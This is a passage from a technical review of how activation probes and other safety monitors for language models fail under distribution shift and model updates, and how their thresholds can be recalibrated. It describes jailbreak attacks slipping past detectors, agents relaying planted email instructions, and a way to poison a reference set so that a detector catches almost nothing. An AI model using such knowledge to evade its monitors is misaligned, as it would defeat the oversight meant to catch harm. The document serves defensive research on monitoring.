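Both failures occur on VSCBench. One Qwen probe caught 91% of the harmful cases but also flagged 79% of the harmless ones. With the threshold reset to allow a 5% false positive rate, it caught 13% of the harmful cases. On MSSBench, the old threshold gave roughly the intended false positive rate for Qwen, but the ranking was still poor.

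Zhang and colleagues also tried a more realistic reset, placing the threshold at the 95th percentile of harmless target scores. This gave false positive rates of 4.2–5.1% in all 16 transfers, which was almost guaranteed because the same harmless cases set the threshold and measured the rate. Detection, averaged over depths, was 6.4–14.4%, almost as high as with the oracle threshold. The reset met their written criterion every time, since it only had to reach 60% of the oracle's detection rate. A detector can meet that criterion while missing nine harmful cases in ten, so the oracle's detection rate needs to be reported alongside it.

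Zhang and colleagues compare the transferred probes with target-trained ones that caught 34–89% of harmful cases. That range needs correcting because the splits kept identical prompts together but allowed the same photograph in both training and test data. In MSSBench, 58.5% of the records reused a training image. On unseen images, the target-trained probes catch 30–41% of harmful cases, as shown in the table. That is still two to five times as many as the transferred probes catch, but the gap is much smaller than it was with the original figures.

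The same kind of split can even reverse a probe's scores. In a third dataset, each photograph appears once with a harmless request and once with a harmful one. Splitting by prompt put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set. Qwen probes that had memorised an image with one label were then tested on it with the opposite label, and they scored between 0.11 and 0.29.

Zhang and colleagues do not establish why transfer was poor, but suggest that a direction fitted to one benchmark's images may not correctly rank another's. Probes without access to the request still scored 0.88 to 0.90 when ranking unseen images from the same benchmark, so the labels depend heavily on the images.

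#### How much detection an AUROC allows

For normally distributed scores with equal variances, the best detection rate at a 5% false positive rate is

1 − Φ(1.645 − √2·Φ⁻¹(AUROC)).

An AUROC of 0.67 gives a catch rate of 15%, and the Qwen probe with that AUROC caught 16% with its oracle threshold. Catching 80% would require an AUROC of about 0.96. If the AUROC after transfer is 0.5 or 0.6, a deployer can therefore expect a new threshold to help little, even before trying one.

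The formula can also greatly overestimate detection. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK against SAA, a jailbreak that combines a fixed template with an optimised suffix. On Llama-2 the AUROC was 0.942, for which the formula predicts 72% detection, but after recalibration on real prompts MTK detected 11% of the attacks. Their scores were clustered just under the threshold, so moving the threshold enough to raise the measured false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased detection to 100%. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 and detected 0.2% of the attacks.

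In both results, the ranking is good overall but bad among the highest-scoring harmless prompts, which are the ones that matter under a strict false positive budget. Neither is ranking loss in the sense of an AUROC near 0.5. Another detector, HiddenDetect, had an AUROC of 0.090 on the same attacks on Llama-3, which is a true reversal. A deployer who sees only that SAA is getting through can't distinguish these three results, but can do so by plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate.

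### When the ranking survives better than the threshold

The video probe in *Have I Seen Enough?* seems to behave in the opposite way to the image probes. In one test, the team trained it on clips from a single source, then applied it to 42 new videos from another benchmark without changing its scaling or layer. Its AUROC was 0.748, compared with 0.832 for a probe trained on the new videos. With the old threshold, it classified 99.3% of the moments as "ready", and only 13.8% of its answers were right. A threshold chosen on data from the new benchmark raised accuracy to 86.8%, and one chosen from eight of that benchmark's videos raised it to 86.5%.

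Most of that recovery comes from the base rate. If the probe calls nearly everything ready and is right 13.8% of the time, then about 14% of the moments are ready, and a detector that always answered "not ready" would be right about 86% of the time. The ranking did survive, as the AUROC shows, but the jump in accuracy isn't evidence of that. Under the normal model, an AUROC of 0.748 corresponds to catching about 24% of positives at a 5% false positive rate.

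At least 99% of the "not ready" moments scored above the threshold, so the scores within that class must have moved. Label shift alone cannot explain the threshold's failure.

#### Writing style, subject and exam

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, varied one property of the input at a time. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a medical exam dataset, and had a language model rewrite each one as textbook prose, a patient's words, clinical shorthand and internet slang. Each question came with a right and a wrong answer. They trained probes on four models using the textbook versions, then tested whether the probes scored the right answers higher than the wrong ones.

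| Change from the training data | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Different medical specialties | 0.03 |
| Different writing style | 0.10 |
| Different exam (MMLU-medical) | 0.12 |
| Different exam (MedMCQA) | 0.21 |

The AUROC on textbook questions averaged 0.775, so the probes kept much of their ability to rank answers across styles, but their cutoffs did not transfer. For one model, the probability cutoff that gave the largest difference between the true and false positive rates ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across the four styles. Half of the answers in every style were right, so a different base rate did not cause this variation.

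That range probably overstates how much the best cutoff moves. Each style had only 200 test cases, which makes the best cutoff noisy. The team also chose the best layer separately for each style, so the cutoffs may belong to different probes. The poor calibration is well supported, though. The average gap between predicted and observed rates was 0.34. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve from scores to probabilities, reduced it to 0.135. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, reduced it only to 0.234, probably because it had too few examples.

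On MedMCQA the AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.60, too low for a new cutoff to help much. Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 of the questions in the style of MedQA, with the answers unchanged, to test whether the layout was to blame. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.561 to 0.559. They suspect the cause is how MedMCQA's wrong answers were written, but they reached this by eliminating other causes and did not test it.

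#### One correction for ten languages

*Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* tests an English-trained probe that predicts whether Qwen3-4B will solve a mathematics problem. On nine other languages, the probe kept most of its ranking ability, but its probabilities became less well calibrated. Probes trained in each language ranked only slightly better, with an average AUROC of 0.758, but their average calibration gap was 0.031, compared with 0.125 for the English-trained probe.

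Platt scaling on validation data from all the languages reduced the gap only to 0.099. A single curve cannot correct errors that differ between languages, and the base rates alone differ widely. Qwen3-4B solved 71.6% of the problems in English and 14.5% in Swahili. If only the base rate differed, a score that meant a 50% chance of success in English would mean about 6% in Swahili. Training on a mixture of the ten languages worked better, without using more examples in total.

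The team used such predictions to send each problem to one of eight model configurations, weighing success against cost. At the setting chosen to maximize success, the English-trained predictions led to 80.8% of the problems being solved. Recalibration raised this to 85.0%, and mixed-language training raised it to 86.6%. But over the full range of cost settings, recalibration closed only about a quarter of the gap between English-trained and mixed-language predictions.

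### Detectors that compare texts

Thresholds on activations are not unusually fragile. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested DonkeyRail, a public classifier that measures how much an email agent's reply overlaps with the messages the agent has retrieved. High overlap is meant to be a sign that the agent is passing on a planted instruction. Xiao sent such instructions through chains of three agents and counted a reply as harmful if both later agents carried out the instruction. Some of the legitimate replies came from tasks in which the user had asked for a quotation or the reuse of a template.

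At its default threshold of 0.5, the classifier caught 11 of the 19 harmful replies by a model called Luna and flagged 70 of its 192 legitimate ones. Xiao then set a stricter threshold for each of two models, using 192 other legitimate replies. Neither new threshold flagged any of the calibration replies. On test replies with new request templates and new source formats, the classifier flagged 15 of 192 for Luna and 69 of 192 for the second model, Sol. It now caught only 1 of Luna's 19 harmful replies. (Sol never passed the instruction on, so it had no harmful replies to catch.)

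The 192 calibration replies came from only 24 request templates, so they are less informative than 192 unrelated replies would be. This could explain some of the increase for Luna but could hardly explain a rate of 36% for Sol. Templates and formats changed together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered. In an earlier run with the same templates in calibration and test, the strict threshold produced no false alarms but missed all 13 harmful replies.

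No threshold would make this a good detector. The AUROC for separating Luna's harmful replies from its legitimate ones was 0.64, and 0.41 in the earlier run. At the default threshold, the classifier flagged every reply that correctly completed a requested quotation or template. Overlap occurs when the model obeys the user as well as when it obeys an attacker, so raising the threshold would flag fewer legitimate replies but miss more harmful ones.

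Xiao also found that the published false positive rates for DonkeyRail and its variants were interpolated between points on a curve. Counting alarms changed the rate in 19 of 21 configurations, including one variant whose rate fell from 50% to 1.5%. The source rate needs to come from a count of alarms before anyone diagnoses a threshold shift.

### Longer tasks raise more alarms

As in Gao's ten-attempt tasks, a monitor that scores every token or step has many chances to raise a false alarm, so its false alarm rate per task rises with task length. Suppose a threshold gives false alarms on 5% of harmless ten-step tasks, and the steps are independent. If the false alarm rate per step stays the same, the rate per task is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%, on twenty-step tasks and 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, on fifty-step tasks.

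The steps in a real task are not independent. If each step has a false alarm rate p, the rate for a task of n steps can lie between p and np, as Gao points out, so nobody can calculate it from the rate per step. Gao therefore calibrates on the highest score in each harmless task. The deployer also needs calibration tasks as long as the ones users will bring.

Even this did not keep the alarm rate steady when the tasks changed. On AgentDojo, the benchmark of hijacked agents, Gao set thresholds for at most 10% false alarms on one group of user tasks. On different tasks, the two main monitors that used activations had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao estimates that a rate of 18.7% or more had a less than 0.2% probability of occurring by chance, so the two groups of tasks evidently differed. An average rate can also hide a concentration of false alarms in one kind of task. With the limit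 set at 5%, a monitor that read only the visible text raised two false alarms in 75 cases, both among the 14 that used the messaging tool Slack.

### Certifying a threshold or abstaining

Setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of a calibration sample gives about 5% false alarms on average, but the true rate can easily be higher for any particular sample. *Learn then Test* (2021) describes a way to control that risk, in which the deployer chooses a limit α on the false positive rate and an acceptable probability δ that the true rate exceeds it.

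1. List candidate thresholds T₁, T₂ and so on.
2. For each one, take as the null hypothesis that its false positive rate is above α.
3. Calculate a p-value from the calibration data. If the threshold flags k of n independent harmless cases, this can be the probability that a binomial variable with n trials and success rate α is k or less.
4. Reject null hypotheses with a method that keeps the chance of even one false rejection below δ. The simplest is to require every p-value to be at most δ divided by the number of candidates.

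Each rejection certifies a threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ, all certified thresholds stay within the limit, so the deployer can pick the one that detects the most. If the procedure certifies none, the detector should abstain.

With 200 harmless cases and α = 5%, an ordinary quantile allows ten alarms. Certifying a single candidate at δ = 5% allows only four, which gives a p-value of 0.026. With ten candidates and the simple correction, only two are allowed. The guarantee therefore requires a higher threshold, which lowers detection.

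Gao's thresholds carry the same type of guarantee, based on the ranks of the calibration scores. In one of Gao's experiments, the method abstained from setting a threshold because 23 independent harmless calibration tasks were too few to certify one, even for a 10% limit. The monitor's AUROC was 0.87. Reporting a false positive rate of zero would have been accurate but uninformative, since a monitor with no threshold never raises an alarm.

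The same procedure can certify two requirements together. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, applied it to robots controlled by models that take in camera images and instructions and output movements. Their probe, a small recurrent network on the model's activations, scores each step and raises an alarm when it expects the robot to fail. They looked for thresholds that satisfy

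Pr(FPR ≤ α and TPR_early ≥ β) ≥ 1 − δ,

where FPR is the share of successful runs with any alarm, TPR_early is the share of failed runs with an alarm no later than the failure, and β is the lowest acceptable value of the latter.

With enough calibration data, raising the threshold can always meet a false positive limit, however badly the scores rank cases. Adding a detection requirement means that both can be met only if the scores separate the classes well enough. If the procedure then abstains because it cannot certify a threshold, the cause may be ranking loss, a shortage of data, or both. Testing both requirements resembles the oracle-threshold test with an allowance for sampling error, and it also needs labelled positive cases.

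All of these guarantees assume that deployment cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. Gao's AgentDojo threshold was also certified, with a false alarm rate of at most 8.9%, but its rate on the new tasks was 18.7%. Podolinsky and colleagues report that when the tasks were familiar, both of their targets held in every certified experiment, compared with 57–71% of experiments for earlier methods. On tasks absent from calibration, the false alarm target held in 40–86% of certified experiments, compared with 0–21% for the earlier methods. These percentages exclude experiments in which no threshold qualified, so they overstate how often a deployer starting with a new probe would get an alarm that stays within its limit.

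## What model updates do to a frozen probe

A model update can make a frozen probe less reliable even when the prompts stay the same. The results of the two largest tests, both from 2026, appear to conflict. In one, fine-tuning often made the probes worse at ranking inputs. In the other, the ranking barely changed, but the false positive rate rose up to 15-fold.

### Ranking after quantisation and fine-tuning

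Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Separate probes detected harmful prompts, high-stakes situations and personal information, and a fourth kind distinguished requests that a model should refuse from safe requests that look dangerous. Each probe used the activation at the last token of the prompt, at one of six layers. Duan then froze the probes and applied them to altered versions of the same models.

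Five of the twelve alterations were forms of *quantisation*, which runs a model at lower numerical precision to save computing resources. Three were fine-tunes with *LoRA*, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Their training data covered general instructions, refusals, and removing personal information from text. Three more merged those additional weights into the original ones. The last, *QLoRA*, trained additional weights on the refusal data, on top of a quantised model.

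Some quantised versions of Gemma were unavailable, leaving 2,520 combinations of model, probe type, update, layer and training subsample. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a big drop and a final AUROC under 0.70 as an operational failure.

| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUROC | Big drop | Operational failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
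| Quantisation of weights only (Qwen) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations (Qwen) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Duan argues that the results differ because quantisation methods aim to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning has no such constraint and can rotate the model's internal coordinates. The difference is large, but the combinations are not all independent evidence for it, because the merged models are mathematically the same as the unmerged ones. The fine-tuning rows therefore rest on four trained sets of additions per model. When Duan retrained the refusal additions with three random seeds, the median change in AUROC varied by at most 0.024.

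The type of probe mattered as much as the type of update. Big drops occurred in 57% of combinations for personal information, 36% for harmful prompts, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. These percentages include the quantised models, which account for only 16 of the 768 big drops, so the rate after fine-tuning alone must be at least 82% for personal information and at most 12% for refusal. Part of the gap may come from the choice of updates, because two of the seven fine-tuned versions had been trained specifically on handling personal information. The personal-information probes were also the weakest before any update, with a median AUROC of 0.848.

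The updated models usually kept the information a probe needs to separate the classes. In 42 combinations, Duan trained a new probe on the updated model's activations, and it recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. After fine-tuning, a direction that separated the classes well still existed, but the frozen probe's weights no longer matched it.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) repeated part of this test on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Quantisation alone lowered the average AUROC of standard probes by 0.002 to 0.036, while refusal fine-tuning lowered it by 0.05 to 0.10. This confirms the contrast between the two kinds of update but casts doubt on the stability of refusal probes. Bakker and Louizos used the same prompt collection (XSTest) and six layers as Duan's refusal probes and, in one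 case, the same model, but different fine-tuning data. A refusal probe that withstands one round of refusal training may therefore not withstand another.

They also tested a probe whose inputs are a prompt's angular distances from a fixed set of example prompts, computed over all six layers together. After the same fine-tunes, this probe lost at most 0.042 on the smaller model and 0.012 on the larger one.

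### False alarm rates after public releases

Shire and Kim tested whether a threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts still flags 1% of them after an update. They studied two groups of updates, 16 in total, between publicly released models with up to 9 billion parameters. In the first group of seven, six updates turn a *base model*, which has learned only to continue text, into a chat model, and one replaces the Llama 3 base model with Llama 3.1. They tested two of the seven on a second dataset, so this group has nine cases. The second group has nine updates, mostly between chat models or successive stages of their training.

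To average out the luck of which harmless prompts set the threshold, Shire and Kim redrew the calibration and test prompts 1,000 times and used five probes in each case. For each draw they divided the false positive rate after the update by the rate before it, with the same threshold and test prompts. These are seven of the 18 cases:

| Update | False positive rate, after ÷ before | True positive rate | AUROC |
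|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first stage of chat training | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo-2-7B, first to second stage | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
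| Mistral-7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 cases and fell to half or less in one. No AUROC moved by more than 0.0058, and by Duan's criteria none of the 18 probes had a problem. In the first row the average rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The 17.4 in the table is an average of ratios, so it differs slightly from the ratio of those averages.)

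In all ten cases where false alarms at least doubled, detection also rose, so the drawback was more wrongly flagged users. They would be concentrated among people whose harmless requests contain alarming words. On the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, which include such requests, a probe at layer 16 flagged 5% before the Mistral base-to-chat update and 48% after it.

The last row is the dangerous case, because detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5% while false alarms nearly disappeared. Hardly any of this loss comes from the small change in ranking. If the scores were normally distributed with equal variances, the old AUROC would give 70% detection at a 1% false positive rate, and the new AUROC would give 66%. With the new AUROC, cutting the false positive rate to 0.055% would reduce detection to 30%. Only one of the 18 cases failed in this direction, too few to estimate how often it happens.

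The hardware and the choice of a linear probe are unlikely to explain these changes. Running the same Mistral weights on two types of graphics processor changed the false positive rate by less than 0.3%. When Shire and Kim replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, the rate still at least doubled in seven of the first group's nine cases, compared with eight for the linear probe.

Some of the smaller increases would be hard to notice in a single deployment, because a 1% threshold based on 1,000 prompts often misses its target even before an update. Shire and Kim tested whether the seven updated models in the first group missed by more than this ordinary error. At 1%, only Mistral and Gemma clearly did, while at 5%, where the ordinary error is smaller, six of the seven did. The relative changes were milder at 5%, where the false positive rate at least doubled in 5 of the 18 cases,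 compared with 10 at 1%.

Eight of the ten large increases came from the first group. This comparison cannot establish whether turning a base model into a chat model disrupts a probe more than later updates do, because the two groups were tested differently. The models in the first group received raw prompts, while the chat models in the second group received prompts in their own chat format, and the probe averaged over only the user's words. Shire and Kim do cite an anonymous paper under review that found smaller threshold shifts when the starting model had already been post-trained. In their own data, four later training stages of OLMo-2 and Tulu-3 changed the false positive rate by at most 22%.

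### Explaining the new rate from the mean and spread

To explain these changes, Shire and Kim used a *two-moment model*, which describes an update by the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before it (μ₀ and σ₀) and after it (μ₁ and σ₁). Each old score s becomes

s′ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀)·σ₁/σ₀,

and the modelled false positive rate is the share of these new scores at or above T. The old scores keep their shape, including any long upper tail. They only shift and stretch.

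When harmless scores follow a standard normal distribution and the threshold is set to flag 1% of them, raising only the mean by 0.5 increases the false positive rate to 3.4%. If the update also raises the standard deviation to 1.2, the rate becomes 6.4%. Changes in the mean and standard deviation can also cancel at one threshold but not at another. If the mean falls by 0.5 and the standard deviation rises to about 1.21, the rate stays at 1%, but a threshold originally set to flag 5% would now flag only 3.9%. A deployer therefore has to check the rate at the threshold in use.

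Before scoring any test prompts from the second group, Shire and Kim wrote down predictions for how well the model would fit. They tested it on 63 combinations of update and layer. The modelled change was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of these combinations, compared with 73.0% for a version that allowed a shift but no stretch.

Those percentages overstate how well both versions work, because the rate hardly changed in 41 of the 63 combinations. In the 22 where it moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model succeeded in 17 and the pure shift in 9. The gap was wider in the first group, which had larger changes. Among its 120 combinations where the rate moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model succeeded in 86% and the pure shift in 27%. This is strong evidence that spread matters, even though the full model fails in about a fifth of the second group's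 cases that most need explaining.

The model can explain the effect of an update but not forecast it, because it uses the mean and spread of the same test scores whose false positive rate it reproduces.

### Checking an update without new labels

A deployer can turn the same idea into a test by keeping the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold. After an update, the deployer runs them through the new model, calculates the new mean and standard deviation of their scores, and computes

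G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)].

G estimates the factor by which the false positive rate has changed, if the scores are roughly normally distributed. Shire and Kim average G over their five probes and raise a warning when the average is at least 2 or at most 0.5. To test the estimate, they measured the actual change on harmless prompts that had not been used to compute G.

They compared several checks on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first group. In a typical draw, the false positive rate had at least doubled or fallen by at least half in about 103 of these, which are labeled "damaged" in the table.

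| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by at least 0.05 or ended under 0.70 | 2% | 100% |
| Estimated rate ratio G | 92% | 90% |
| Counting alarms on the stored prompts | 94% | 89% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for any change in the scores | 97% | 54% |

The AUROC rule misses almost all of the damage. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions, would flag nearly half of the harmless updates for investigation because it detects changes that have little effect near the threshold.

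With 1,000 stored prompts, counting alarms works about as well as the formula. The formula is more useful when prompts are scarce, since 200 prompts would produce only two alarms at a 1% rate. In a test with 200 prompts, G was better than counting at ranking damaged combinations above undamaged ones.

General measures of how much a model has changed are poor substitutes for retesting the probe. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the probe's false positive rate tripled, even though a standard index of similarity between the two models' activations was at least 0.993 at every layer (1 means equivalent).

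The 92% comes from many layers in only nine cases, so it is less certain than a figure from 156 separate updates. For Qwen2.5, the check found on average only one of about three damaged layers. The check also uses no harmful prompts, so it cannot detect ranking loss or reversal. If a monitor scores users' prompts, its ranking is fairly easy to check after a model update, because the old labels are still correct and the deployer only has to run the labelled prompts through the new model. A monitor that scores the model's replies is harder to check, because the updated model may write different replies that need new labels.

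Duan tried to predict the loss of AUROC before testing the updated model, using the type of update, the layer, the probe's original performance and the geometry of the original activations. For a type of update absent from the predictor's training data, predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.72, against 0.58 for the best lookup table of past averages. For a new model, the predictor was only slightly better than the table (0.67 against 0.64). Such predictions can help a deployer decide which probes to retest first, but they do not estimate the false positive rate at the old threshold.

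### Why safety training moved the threshold most

Shire and Kim also fine-tuned the Mistral-7B v0.1 base model themselves, using LoRA on one general instruction dataset, Alpaca, and two safety datasets, HH-harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF. Fine-tuning on the safety datasets raised the probe's false positive rate far more than fine-tuning on Alpaca did. After 25 training steps on Alpaca, the rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target. It was 21 times its target after 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF and 34 times after 25 steps on HH-harmless.

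The HH-harmless figure is less trustworthy because some of the training conversations contained prompts from the test set. PKU-SafeRLHF had no exact overlap. Its error, averaged over all layers on a logarithmic scale, was more than five times that of Alpaca after 25, 100 and 400 steps. The damage was greatest after only 25 steps.

The direction in which activations move explains most of the difference. If the average harmless activation moves by a vector of length L, in the probe's standardised units, the average score moves by |w|·L·cos θ, where θ is the angle between that movement and the probe's direction. At layer 12 after 25 steps, L was 29 for Alpaca and 51 for PKU-SafeRLHF, less than a twofold difference. The cosine was −0.001 for Alpaca and 0.041 for PKU-SafeRLHF, about 30 times larger in magnitude.

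Even with a cosine of 0.041, the movement was almost perpendicular to the probe's direction, but it was large enough for this slight alignment to raise the scores considerably. For comparison, a random direction in the model's 4,096-dimensional activation space has an average absolute cosine of 0.012 with the probe.

Shire and Kim interpret this to mean that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side the probe treats as harmful. That is plausible, since safety training makes a model respond more strongly to signs of danger, but they did not test it causally. The experiment covers one base model and one training run per dataset. Deployers still have a particular reason to recheck an alarm after a safety fine-tune, which they might otherwise consider the least risky kind of update.

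### Why the studies disagree about ranking

The two studies disagree partly because they don't report all the same measures. Duan never reports the false positive rate at an unchanged threshold, so Duan's probes may also have had threshold shifts. But the AUROC results differ too. Duan's probes lost a median of 0.037 after LoRA fine-tuning, while none of Shire and Kim's lost more than 0.006 after a public release.

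The kind of update cannot be the whole explanation. Shire and Kim's own LoRA fine-tunes lowered AUROC by a median of 0.009, a quarter of Duan's figure. The models, detection tasks and amount of training also differed, and Shire and Kim say they cannot tell which difference is responsible.

The token positions a probe reads probably affect how much a model update changes its results. Duan used the last token, while Shire and Kim averaged over many. When Shire and Kim repeated the second group with probes at the last position of the formatted prompt, the largest loss of AUROC grew to 0.048, just short of Duan's limit for a big drop. After the first stage of OLMo-2's chat training, the false positive rate rose to 5.9 times its old value with averaging but fell to about half at the last position. A chat model begins its reply right after that position, so training on replies might well change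 the activations there more than in the rest of the prompt. But Shire and Kim also chose new layers for this test, so position may not account for all of the difference.

The choice of layer also contributes. Shire and Kim's main results use the layer that ranked prompts best before the update, while Duan included all six layers. AUROC fell by as much as 0.106 at other layers of the models in Shire and Kim's first group.

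A small drop in AUROC can accompany a large drop in detection at a strict threshold. For Duan's high-stakes probes, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the median detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell by 12 percentage points. Duan fixed the false positive rate at 1% both before and after the update, so the drop in detection reflects worse ranking near the top of the score range, which a new threshold cannot fix. The size of this drop is imprecise because each test set had at most about 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% false positive rate corresponds to only one or two false positives.

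### Why updates seldom reverse a probe

An update would reverse a probe's scores only if it turned the direction from harmless to harmful activations much further than researchers usually observe. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured this turn for four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each had two successors, a chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on text from its stronger R1 model. The direction from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe prompts turned by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC of the unchanged base-model probe on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

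Geometry explains much of this stability. If each class forms a round cloud of the same size and an update rotates the direction between the class means by θ, a probe aligned with the old direction keeps cos θ of the new separation. For the reasoning model based on Qwen2.5-32B, a newly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.958, which corresponds to class means 2.44 standard deviations apart. A rotation of 30.5° reduces that separation to 2.11 and the predicted AUROC to 0.93, compared with the old probe's actual score of 0.942. Under the same assumption, the old probe's ranking reverses only if the rotation exceeds 90°.

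The alarm rate was less stable. At the default threshold, an estimated one-half chance of harm, the base models' probes flagged 29–42% of a second set of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the reasoning models. This matches the pattern Shire and Kim found, although Tsatsos had not set the threshold to give a particular false alarm rate.

*Feature Drift*, by Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, may explain why ranking survives better than thresholds. It compares base and chat models using sparse autoencoders and concludes that the base model's features stay relevant after fine-tuning but activate in different patterns. A probe built on those features could still separate the classes while its typical scores change.

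None of the public updates that Shire and Kim or Tsatsos tested reversed a probe's scores at the layers used for their main results. Duan does not report how many AUROCs ended below 0.5, but the share is at most 13.8%, which is the share of fine-tuned combinations that ended below 0.70.

Reinforcement learning may be an exception. *The Probe Went Silent* (bigsnarfdude, 2026) reports that the mean off-domain AUROC in Taufeeque and colleagues' work fell from 0.991 to 0.376 after ordinary training on a coding task, with no penalty for being detected. In that case, the model had changed and the inputs were also unfamiliar. Reinforcement learning does not always have such an effect, since Tsatsos found that activations had barely changed in the available reinforcement-learning versions of the same base models.

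The stability also depends on the new model having started from the old one's weights. Bakker and Louizos moved standard probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and activation length but were trained separately. On trivia and safety tasks, those probes ranked examples no better than chance.

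## Repairing a frozen probe after the model changes

After a model update, a deployer can change a probe's threshold, the scaling of its inputs, or the activations it receives. None of these repairs needs new labels, but each needs different data. Shire and Kim tested them on the nine cases in their first group of updates, aiming for a 1% false positive rate. Seven cases use prompts from Aegis 2.0 and two use WildGuardMix, both public collections labelled for safety. A value of 1 in the last column means the repair hit the target exactly.

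| Repair | Data needed | False positive rate ÷ target |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | 1,000 harmless prompts | 0.96–1.02 |
| Threshold that keeps the share of all prompts flagged constant | Unlabelled traffic, 1% harmful before and after | 0.98–1.09 |
| The same | Unlabelled traffic, 1% harmful before and 5% after | 0.12–0.31 (Aegis) |
| New input scaling | The probe's training prompts, half of them harmful | 1.01–1.71 |
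| The same | Unlabelled traffic, 1% harmful | 4.7–9.8 (Aegis), 21.9 and 24.4 (WildGuardMix) |
| Map from the new activations to the old ones | Harmless prompts run through both models | Off by more than 1.5 times in six or all nine cases, depending on the map |

### Resetting the threshold

The most accurate repair in the table is also the simplest. The deployer runs the 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model once, scores them with the probe's old weights and scaling, and chooses a new threshold T′ by the original rule. This requires having kept the prompts, not just their old scores.

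The range of 0.96 to 1.02 comes from averages over many random draws of the reference prompts, and a single reset is less precise. With 1,000 prompts, the resulting false positive rate has a standard deviation of about 0.31 percentage points, so a deployer aiming for 1% will usually end up between 0.4% and 1.6%. Using 5,000 prompts would reduce the standard deviation to 0.14 points.

A reset does not always restore the old detection rate. On Aegis, the Mistral base-to-chat update raised detection from 40% to 79%, but removing the extra false alarms lowered it to 35%. On WildGuardMix, detection was 71% before the update and 63% after the reset. In the other seven cases, detection after the reset was close to its original level or higher.

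Resetting the threshold should help most when an update has lowered the probe's scores, because the new threshold is then lower too. The clearest example is the Mistral chat update that halved detection. Shire and Kim don't report reset results for it, but the update barely changed how the probe ranked inputs, so a reset should recover most of the loss.

The reference prompts must also resemble the harmless prompts that users will send. In an anonymous paper that Shire and Kim cite, resetting the threshold on traffic from a different population left the false positive rate off target. Anyone who can add a few high-scoring harmful prompts to the reference set can raise the new threshold until the detector catches almost nothing.

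With only a few hundred stored prompts, the deployer can instead move the threshold in the way that the two-moment model moves scores, using the means and standard deviations of the harmless scores before and after the update:

T′ = μ₁ + (T − μ₀)·σ₁/σ₀.

In the earlier example, the mean rose by 0.5 and the standard deviation rose to 1.2. The formula raises the threshold from 2.33 to 3.29, which returns the false positive rate from 6.4% to 1%. The formula is exact only if the score distribution keeps its shape. Shire and Kim also tried the formula on a detector that scores prompts by similarity instead of using a linear probe. On Qwen2.5, it cut that detector's true positive rate to 0.3% or less at layers 4 to 26.

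### Setting the threshold from unlabelled traffic

A deployer without a harmless reference set can use *quantile transfer*. Before the update, the deployer scores a sample of unlabelled traffic and records q, the share of prompts that score at or above T. After the update, the deployer chooses T′ so that a share q of traffic scores at or above T′.

The weakness of this method is that q combines false alarms with correct detections. If a share π of the traffic is harmful, then

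q = (1 − π)·FPR + π·TPR,

where FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates. Holding q constant keeps the false positive rate roughly constant only if π stays the same and detection changes little.

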